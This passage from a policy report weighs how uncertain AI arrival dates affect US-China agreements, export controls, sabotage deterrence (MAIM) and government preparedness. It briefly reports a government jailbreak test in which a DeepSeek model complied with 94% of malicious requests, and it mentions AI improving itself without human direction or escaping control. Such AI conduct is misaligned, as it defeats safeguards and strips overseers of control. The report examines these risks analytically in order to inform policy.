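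Verification would also give governments power over their own citizens. The critic of the plan's dispute procedures objects that inspectors could read what people ask their AI because, for most computing power, the plan would not guarantee that companies delete customers' data. Kokotajlo replies that surveillance would be worse in most alternatives and the plan could still work with stronger privacy rules. But those rules would be easy to drop later because the deal between the two countries does not depend on them.

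### If the deal breaks down

The AI Futures Project estimates about a 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Davidson warns that a race after a collapse could be far worse than the one the agreement prevented. Under the plan, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

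| Deal collapses | Growth in computing power | Intelligence explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before any growth | none | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100-fold | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | less than a day |

A reader of Davidson's post objects that the last figure can't be right, because some experiments take a week to give results no matter how many chips a company has. Even so, a country that broke the deal would start with more chips and could immediately use every algorithm that the two governments had judged too dangerous.

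The plan calls for destroying the chips if a country cheats, but Davidson doubts that governments would do it. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it would stop a country from punishing a cheat, since destroying the other side's data centres means losing its own. China would have an extra reason to hold back. After mutual destruction, each country would be left with the old chips it keeps in storage, and China's computing power would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth.

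Davidson leans toward the opposite plan, in which governments stop building chips and let software improve slowly. If the agreement collapsed, there would then be less computing power to race with. But secret projects can copy software more easily than they can build data centres. MIRI's draft also lets chip production continue, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country without existing chips and factories might need a decade or more to build what it needed to break out of the agreement. They judged that monitoring could make up for the shorter warning.

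How much these risks count against a deal depends on what would happen without one. If the race in 2030 is as dangerous as Kokotajlo believes, even a 52% chance of a lasting deal is a large gain. But someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away would expect the plan to allow years of growth in the computing power that makes a later race dangerous.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

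Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

In September, at a summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". Neither announcement gives the expected arrival of more powerful AI as the reason.

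The American name, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says AI must develop under human control.

At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

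The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the most specific promise from Shenzhen the next day, saying the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks mentions the promise, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Compliance would also be hard to check. Harack lists detailed rules for AI in weapons among those that face severe political obstacles to verification.

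The British government is much more open about citing near-term AI as a reason for an international agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law.

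Nothing announced so far limits training or counts chips. These steps resemble Friedman's modest first measures far more than Plan A. They could still lead to stronger measures, as the Vienna Convention did. It committed governments mainly to research and cooperation on the ozone layer, and binding limits took effect three years and nine months later. If the September dialogue led to limits on AI at that speed, they would take effect in mid-2030. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives that year if nobody makes a deal.

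## Short timelines as a reason to stay ahead or to deter rivals

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in other countries. Many supporters of such rules expect transformative AI as soon as treaty advocates do, and fear it for some of the same reasons, but they conclude that the United States must secure its lead over China. Others expect a standoff in which each country threatens to sabotage the other's AI projects, because they doubt that either would let its rival reach superintelligence undisturbed.

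### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the best-known version of the argument in June 2024. His book-length *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI as soon as 2027. Lawfare noted at the time that he was also raising an investment fund based on the same thesis.

One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligence would bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. Aschenbrenner compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. They won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Fearon doubts this.

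Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that it could still control its AI, but one only two months ahead could not and would probably rush.

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that if both governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. A treaty on AI would also be less stable than the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, because a few months of secret work might be enough to win. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would promise to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI.

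The timing of this offer is the weakest part of the plan. As in the earlier example of two rivals who know the date, nothing would force the winner to keep its promises, and the loser would have a strong reason to attack first. Aschenbrenner himself expects a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival's lead becomes permanent. A large lead may give engineers more time for safety, but the incentive to go to war is strongest while a country is building that lead.

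His forecasts about China have had mixed results. He warned that Chinese companies could become competitive, and they have. But he also expected that they could make adequate chips in large numbers within a few years, and that electricity would limit them more than chips would, whereas chips have been the main constraint so far.

In a letter to his fund's investors dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner still predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028* (Dina, 2026). The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was up 88.5% for the year to September. His bets show that he takes the forecast seriously, but he also earns more if investors believe it.

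### Amodei's case for chip controls

Since January 2025, Amodei has linked his case for chip controls to the date he expects powerful AI to arrive. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes his prediction that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, he argued, the United States and its allies would, at least for a time, be the only ones with such AI. A year later, when Trump moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Amodei called the idea "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

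Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, sets out the full case. The company expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028 and argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, Chinese use of American chips abroad, and distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of another company's model, which Anthropic says Chinese companies do through thousands of fake accounts.

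The paper warns above all that AI would free the Chinese Communist Party from relying on human enforcers. It also argues that a close race would make companies on both sides careless, and that Chinese companies already take fewer precautions. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

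In the autumn Amodei combined this case with a call to slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead. If American companies are six months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead lasts a year. A 24-month lead would last four years, so on this view chip controls provide time for safety work by extending the lead.

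Amodei's latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He rejects a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants the US to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the Chinese technology analyst Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that slowing AI would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models, so it would profit from the controls it recommends.

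The first objection is more serious. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat works only if China can avoid the restrictions by agreeing, so promising to keep the controls in any case gives China less reason to agree.

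### What a chip shortage is worth, and when

ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes the dispute over chip sales as fundamentally a question of timelines. If AI takes over AI research, chips will run the researchers as well as the experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas model used earlier, a country with 12 times its rival's chips would then have 12 times its rival's research input. If people still do most of the research, the same advantage in chips matters less.

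Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes two sides in the American debate. Anthropic and its allies think AI able to build its own successors is near and could give the leader a decisive advantage. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, sees such AI as another step in ordinary progress. He argues that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, while tighter controls would push it to make its own.

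Rhodium estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use under two policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud companies. The stricter one blocks smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences for H200 chips.

| American advantage | Looser policy | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times |
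| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| 2030, if it grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

In 2027 the stricter policy clearly helps the American side, because China can't build enough factories by then to change the result. By 2030 its effect depends on why Chinese production grows. If Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency equally hard under either policy, strict controls give a larger American advantage in every row. But if strict controls cause the faster growth, the right comparison is between slow growth under the looser policy and fast growth under the stricter one. Both give the American side a fivefold advantage, so the stricter controls would have gained it nothing by 2030 and left China with a stronger chip industry for the 2030s.

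The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that controls bought time but also created a Chinese industry independent of the West. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures are good evidence that controls will not backfire by 2028, but weak evidence about 2035, by which time Chinese factories could have had years of guaranteed customers.

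A rough conversion of computing advantage into time shows why the date of transformative AI matters so much. Training computation has been growing about fivefold a year, so an advantage of *R* times equals a lead of about log *R* / log 5 years. Doubling the advantage adds about five months, which could be decisive during an intelligence explosion but would hardly matter if AI spread through the economy over decades.

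If computing power grows only 1.5-fold a year in the 2030s, a twofold advantage in it amounts to a lead of about 20 months. Export controls could therefore still be useful if AGI arrives late, provided that China has not caught up in chipmaking by then.

### The November rule and the gap between models

The rule of 19 November extends US controls to Chinese companies' use of advanced chips outside China. Earlier controls restricted shipments to China but not this use, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in Southeast Asian data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence for its chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,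 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American customers.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention AGI or any date for it.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, may be among those affected. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say it expects the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access entirely. If each release still brought as much improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast. Starting six months behind, it would be a year behind by November 2027 and about 18 months behind by the end of 2028, within the range Anthropic wants.

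This is a company's own worst-case expectation. The rule requires licences and does not ban access outright, and its effect will depend on enforcement. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based supplier suspected of serving Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials. The department put Megaspeed on its restricted list only in late November.

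Estimates of the current gap with China depend on what people compare. In May Anthropic put American models "at least several months ahead", and the AI Futures Project estimates the lead at about six months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China and a group of countries around the G7 as equal in AI models but far apart in many related areas.

| Part of the industry | Who is ahead |
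|---|---|
| Raw materials | China, by a wide margin |
| Energy | China |
| Semiconductors | G7 group, by a wide margin |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7 group, by a wide margin |
| AI models | Equal |
| Connectivity | G7 group, slightly |
| Connected devices | China, by a wide margin |
| Applications and services | G7 group, by a wide margin |

These judgements do not necessarily conflict, because a six-month lead in the best model may make little difference to who can compete for customers. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. American companies have unreleased models much stronger than their public ones, so the true gap is larger if Chinese companies are not holding back stronger models to a similar degree.

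The gap in models is smaller than expected from the gap in chips. By the conversion above, a sixfold advantage in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies seem to make up the difference through skilled engineering, published research and distillation. If distillation accounts for much of the difference, stopping it could widen the gap in models even without tighter chip controls.

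Bauschard objects that a lead in AI models may not give a country power. A country that wants AI-guided drones still needs minerals, factories and trained soldiers, and China is strong in much of this. His objection is weaker for cyberattacks, where a better model can be useful within weeks. Anthropic also emphasises cyberattacks when it argues that a lead of months matters.

### Deterrence by sabotage

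Some strategists think neither country could keep a decisive lead long enough to use it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that AI projects are easy to damage. A state that saw its rival close to superintelligence could corrupt a training run, hack the data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it. Since each side knows this, neither should try for a decisive lead. The three call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and present it as a description of what may soon exist, not as a call to attack anyone.

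For the threat to work, several things have to be true:

- Each state can see what its rival is building, through spies or because the data centres are too big to hide.
- It can do enough damage before the project gives its owner a decisive advantage.
- It can tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI.
- Its rival believes it would really attack, and both understand which attacks would lead to war.

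Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to make these conditions more likely, such as building data centres far from cities and agreeing on how to inspect them. But companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, and Rhodium Group describes self-improvement as a spectrum with no single threshold. Without an obvious moment to strike, a state may act too late or attack a project that its rival considers harmless.

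*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a more serious problem. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missiles could stop them, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival's superintelligence would do a state 100 units of harm, and the state attacks when the expected benefit exceeds the harm from retaliation.

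| Attack | Cost of retaliation | Chance that it works | State attacks if the danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking a poorly protected project | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| Hacking a well-protected project | 5 | 10% | 50% |
| Missile strike | 40 | 90% | 44% |

Danger here means the chance that the rival will succeed unless somebody stops it. While projects are easy to hack, the state responds when the danger reaches 10%, using an attack that probably won't start a war. Once projects are well protected, it waits until the danger reaches 44%, then fires missiles.

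Aschenbrenner wants American companies to protect their secrets and systems much better, which would weaken the mild forms of deterrence that make MAIM bearable. But poor security lets in thieves as well as saboteurs, and a government can hardly ask its companies to leave their models open to both. The deal in *AI 2040* avoids part of this problem by leaving each side's new data centres within the other's reach, though it also requires inspections.

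MAIM also depends on governments believing that timelines are short. A government that expects superintelligence in 2060 would not risk even a small conflict over a data centre in 2027. If only one side believes in short timelines, only that side will threaten sabotage.

The standoff could involve more than two countries. More states with good hackers would make it harder for anyone to hide or protect a project, and might let countries without strong AI companies of their own keep some influence. But each additional state could also misread the evidence and attack by mistake. If each state independently had a 2% chance of doing so each year, the yearly chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 4% with two states and about 18% with ten. Ten states would also find it harder than two to agree on what counts as a bid for superintelligence.

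### Is China racing?

The arguments for staying ahead and for MAIM both assume that China is trying to reach superintelligence, or soon will be. China's published strategy concentrates on using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to public services, but sets no date for AGI. Goujon and colleagues likewise describe China's vision as centered on diffusion.

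Beijing's approach to American chips also suggests that it does not expect a decisive contest soon. According to Rhodium Group, it is trying to do without them so that Chinese chipmakers can grow. If Beijing expected such a contest within two years, it would probably buy every chip it could get and worry about self-sufficiency later. However, it may instead be preparing for Washington to cut off its supply. China also shows no sign of gathering its companies into a single national project, a step *AI 2027* predicted for mid-2026.

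Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official plan. DeepSeek says it is pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the company's goal in September 2025. Anthropic says China's armed forces are also buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The evidence fits a country that competes hard in AI and wants it used everywhere, but whose leaders have not organised a race for superintelligence. That is only partly reassuring, because American companies took the lead without a national project.

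China could be a serious competitor even if it focuses on diffusion. Anthropic warns that a country with slightly worse models could gain the advantage if it put them to use faster. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, China's AI Plus may be a better plan for gaining power than a race to the best model.

### Does talk of short timelines create the race?

Some critics think the race exists largely because influential people keep saying there is one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that a winner-takes-all view of AI has taken hold in Washington and makes conflict with China more likely, possibly over Taiwan. Political scientists call the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Bauschard applies this idea to Amodei's plan, arguing that a large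 lead Americans may see as a margin for safety may look to Beijing like a closing window in which to act.

Whether talk can start a race depends on what each side wants. Suppose a state values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

The state would most like both sides to hold back, but fears being the only one to do so. If it thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so it should hold back if *q* is above two-thirds. Speeches claiming that transformative AI is near could lower *q* from 75% to 60% and so start a race that neither side wanted. If the state comes to believe that winning alone would bring lasting dominance, worth 5 instead of 3, it will race whatever it thinks its rival will do.

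Defenders of a national lead reply that governments would compete anyway because AI is useful. A lot of evidence supports this. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and China's chip programme began even earlier. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a Chinese security analyst compared it to an automatic gun facing people with swords. The analyst was reacting to what the model could already do to computer networks, not to a forecast. Two years of American talk about a race for AGI also did not lead Beijing to organise one.

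But talk does affect policy slightly. Rhodium Group finds that the American debate over chip controls depends on how near and how decisive self-improving AI is. China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's September essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", though it was responding to his demand for controls, not his timeline.

Claims that the winner of a race to AGI will dominate the world are probably more dangerous than claims about when AGI will arrive. A government that expects AGI in 2029 has more to gain from racing alone if it thinks the winner will dominate the world than if it thinks AGI might escape anyone's control. Amodei's autumn essays contain both warnings, and Beijing's public reply addressed the one about dominance.

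## Deciding without knowing the date

Governments have to choose among these policies without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. In early 2026, even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave an 80% range from 2027 to past 2050. In August, according to Wiblin, Ord still had a median of 2038 but could not rule out arrival within nine months. Governments can't wait for the forecasts to agree or pay for every plan that one of them would justify.

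### When a small chance is enough

By the rule from the start of the report, acting early makes sense if the chance of early arrival, times the loss that early action would avert, exceeds the cost of acting too soon. Dividing that cost by the averted loss gives the lowest chance that justifies acting early. The table applies this to two hypothetical measures, with amounts in billions of euros and "early" meaning before 2031.

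| | Office that tests AI models | Public data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.5 | 300 |
| Loss averted if AI arrives early | 20 | 500 |
| Lowest chance that justifies it | 2.5% | 60% |
| Expected benefit at a 10% chance | 2 | 50 |
| Expected benefit at a 50% chance | 10 | 250 |

A 10% chance is more than enough for the testing office, while a 50% chance is too low for the data centres.

The thresholds also show when it matters to a government which forecaster is right. The answers of the LEAP expert panel imply a 3 to 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028. These are forecasts of different things, but all of them exceed the office's 2.5% threshold, so the office is worth having whoever is right. Only the most aggressive forecasts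 justify the data centres. The dispute over timelines matters most for measures whose thresholds lie between those two.

### What the threshold leaves out

For those measures, the government has to decide how much to trust each forecaster, and nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive that would settle the question. Suppose it uses probabilities of 4% for the panel, 20% for Ord and 50% for the AI Futures Project. Weighting them equally gives about 25%, but putting 80% of the weight on the panel and 10% on each of the others gives about 10%.

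One alternative is to compare regrets, meaning how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. Building the office when AI comes late wastes 0.5, while failing to build it when AI comes early forgoes 19.5. Building the data centres when AI comes late wastes 300, while failing to build them when AI comes early forgoes 200. Choosing the smaller regret in each case means building the office and not the data centres. This method uses no probabilities, so it gives a one-in-a-million scenario as much influence as one with an even chance. The government still has to judge probabilities when it decides which scenarios are likely enough to consider.

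The formula also treats the chance of early arrival as fixed, although forecasts can change it. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target the industry planned around. A government that announces it is preparing for AGI by 2030 may attract money and talent that bring the date closer.

Some costs are also hard to express in euros. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, block open-source development and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. These costs are spread out and slow to appear, whereas a disaster that catches a government unprepared is vivid and easy to blame on someone. That difference could make officials too cautious, or not cautious enough if they expect the disaster to happen under their successors.

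Political attention is also limited, so a measure that passes the test on its own may still be a bad choice if it uses up a parliament's only chance that term to pass something better.

### The cost of a false alarm

Ord, writing for Forethought, warns that when a forecast gives a year as its median, most people treat that year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Many outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, so he expects some people to call its authors discredited when 2027 comes. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, those who warned about it may by then have lost much of their influence. This is Ord's judgement, and he offers no measurements to support it.

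Suppose a public warning takes no resources to issue, but if AI doesn't arrive in the period, people take the next warning less seriously, and the loss that the next warning averts falls from 100 to 75. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives in the period, the first warning reduces the expected benefit of the next one by 0.8 × 25 = 20. The first warning is then worth issuing only if it would avert a loss of more than 20 / 0.2 = 100 when AI does arrive.

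Vague claims avoid obvious failure, but people can't learn from how they turn out. Negele and colleagues report that in 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, said the EU had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Whether that came true depends on what "approach" means.

Most preparation doesn't require a public date. A government can open a testing office, for example, because current models already need testing. If it publishes a forecast, it can give the full probability distribution and say in advance what it would conclude if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2030. Some people would still call a 20% forecast wrong if the event didn't happen, but the government could better answer them by pointing to what it had published.

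### Three kinds of measures

A measure's value if AI comes late matters as much as its cost. Let *B* be the loss it averts if AI comes early, *V* its value if AI comes late, *C* its cost and *p* the chance of early arrival. Acting is worthwhile if

*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *V* > *C*.

The 60% threshold for the data centres is based on the assumption that they would be worthless if AI came late. If companies still used them in that case, and they were worth 200, the threshold would drop to 33%. If they were worth 300, they would pay for themselves on any timeline. If they instead did 200 of damage, perhaps by driving up electricity prices for years, the threshold would rise to 71%.

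| Kind of measure | Examples | What happens if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on any timeline | Monitoring of AI progress, cybersecurity, crisis channels between governments, technical staff | They help with the AI that already exists |
| Useful only if AI comes soon | Emergency plans built around today's leading companies, strict safety rules for the next two years' models | The companies and methods will have changed |
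| Harmful if AI comes late | Export controls that lead China to build its own chip industry, detailed rules that are hard to repeal | The damage continues after the reason for the measure has gone |

A policy's design can change how its value depends on when transformative AI arrives. A rule that expires in 2030 unless parliament renews it may be useful only if AI arrives soon, while the same rule without an end date could be harmful if AI arrives late.

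In September 2025, about 80 people from government, research and industry met in the US Capitol to discuss measures that don't require a confident forecast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists the options from the meeting, including independent testing, war games, secure channels through which AI companies can report incidents, and a coordination office modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center. Panelists were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI". The original project was secret and controlled by the government, while private companies in many countries now develop AI.

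The EU has adopted at least one plan of this kind. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) starts from the effects that advanced models are already having on cyberattack and cyberdefence.

*AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, tried to identify such measures systematically. It scored more than 40 options against five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement, and kept 20 that did well in all five, though their value varies between futures. A single European capital market, for example, is critical in an arms race but less urgent in a plateau. It also scores low on political feasibility and high on difficulty.

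Half of the 20 options are not specific to AI, and European governments already had reasons to adopt some of them. These options are safe choices but weak support for the critical-window argument, because they would be sensible even if AI mattered no more in the late 2020s than later. The think tank also says the options depend on each other and that carrying out only some of them might not deliver partial results, which would make the package riskier than the individual options appear.

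*Enough about AI timelines*, a forum post, goes further and recommends a pause in AI development as a policy that works on any timeline. It argues that a strategy that changes with every new model is too fragile. That is a fair criticism of some planning, and a pause doesn't depend on knowing exactly how capable AI is. But the date still matters, because a pause that starts now could give up decades of benefits if dangerous AI is 40 years away. Someone who thinks the alternative is extinction may accept that loss, but then they are justifying the pause by the size of the danger rather than by the claim that it works on any timeline.

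Some work, such as founding a research field or training a generation of officials, takes years and is useful only if AI comes late. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he thinks there is about a four-in-five chance that there is still time. He recommends that governments give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk may already have gone too far in that direction.

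### When waiting pays

A government can also wait for better evidence before making an expensive choice. At a 50% chance of early arrival, building the data centres now, at a cost of 300, has an expected loss of 50. Suppose the government will learn for certain within a year whether AI is coming early, but starting late cuts the averted loss from 500 to 400. If it waits and builds only if AI is coming early, its expected gain is 0.5 × (400 − 300) = 50. If the delay cut the averted loss to 300 or less, waiting would gain nothing.

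*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) examines a similar choice in climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. AI may be closer to the second case. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved before the events arrive. Forecasters changed their dates several times in 2026, but some changes reversed earlier ones, so another year of forecasts may not make the date more certain.

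### Commitments that depend on capabilities

A government can commit to act when AI reaches a measured level of ability instead of choosing a date. It has to specify who measures this, what result counts and what happens next. Negele and colleagues suggest possible triggers for emergency decision-making, such as AI that can do month-long tasks on its own, widespread disruption of the labour market, or a credible demonstration that AI could help someone cause a catastrophe.

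Triggers make agreement easier because people don't need to share a timeline. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can accept strict rules that apply only to AI systems able to work autonomously for a month, since that person expects the rules to go unused for a long time. Much of the burden also arises only if the capability appears.

The main difficulty is that the response may start too late. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once its 50% time horizon reaches a working year, or 2,000 hours, and the response takes two years to prepare. The table shows how much time would be left if preparation began when the time horizon reached one working month, and how low the trigger would have to be to leave the full two years.

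| Time horizon doubles every | Time from a working month to a working year | Trigger needed for two years' warning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 13 months | about 20 hours |
| 7 months | 25 months | about 4.6 working weeks |

On the slow trend, a trigger set at one month leaves just enough time to respond. On the fast trend, the same trigger would make the response 11 months late. The trigger should have been set at 20 hours, a level the best models passed during 2026. Allowing another four months to test a model and publish the result would lower it to about 9 hours.

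Evidence that AI has crossed a threshold could realistically arrive four months late. METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July 2026, but it did not publish its assessment of the company's pace until November. Measurement can also fail, as when METR could not find the limit of Claude Mythos 5, and companies may have stronger models that outsiders cannot test.

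A lower trigger gives more warning but also more false alarms. Suppose a government uses two independent tests, each with an 80% chance of catching a dangerous model in time and a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one. If it acts only when both tests flag a model, it wrongly flags just 4% of harmless models but catches only 64% of dangerous ones. If it acts when either test flags a model, it catches 96% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 36% of harmless ones. A sensible compromise is to let one test trigger minor steps, such as an urgent inspection, and to require stronger evidence for drastic ones.

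The more effective solution is to shorten the response time. A trigger that would come two years too late for an unprepared government may leave enough time for one that has already drafted the law, trained the inspectors and built the equipment. Governments have to pay for those preparations before anyone sees the capability, so triggers reduce the need to act early but don't remove it.

### RAND's advice on timing

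Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND recommends clear triggers for reassessing policy but warns against automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams and reached the top of tests that were meant to last for years, and policy didn't change much after any single milestone. People find it hard to choose a threshold in advance, and they argue about its meaning when AI crosses it. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the review, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.)

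The authors would rather match each type of policy to the evidence that matters for it.

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests demonstrate a capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the timeline | These take years, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
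| Help for workers | When effects on jobs and wages appear | Governments can observe these effects and adjust |

They add that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since building a testing office too early does far less harm than missing a dangerous capability. Even the slowest type of policy needs early work, because governments need years to set up retraining programmes, unemployment insurance and benefits that workers can take from job to job. If AI suddenly replaced many workers, a government that began this work only after the layoffs would be too late.

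The second row is contentious. The review treats steady support for American AI research as sensible on any timeline, but people who fear losing control of AI would disagree, because faster research could lead to dangerous systems sooner, while safety work is still behind.

The review proposes tracking five things to follow progress: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic benefits, investment in computing power, and abilities that matter for national security. It also says yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Results on FrontierMath soon confirmed this. In early 2026 the review rated AI well below expert level on the benchmark, and by September the best score was 94%.

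### RAND Europe's advice to the EU

In a report published by RAND Europe in December 2025, Negele and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a group of countries that don't control the leading AI companies. They define AGI fairly loosely, as AI that matches or beats humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and conclude that it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They give no probability for that range, so readers can't put it directly into the threshold formula. They argue only that early arrival is likely enough to deserve serious attention.

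They find gaps in what European governments know, what Europe has and how it makes decisions:

- Europe has no leading AI company, so officials often depend on outsiders to judge technical claims. Negele and colleagues note that Germany does not take part in key international forums on AI safety.
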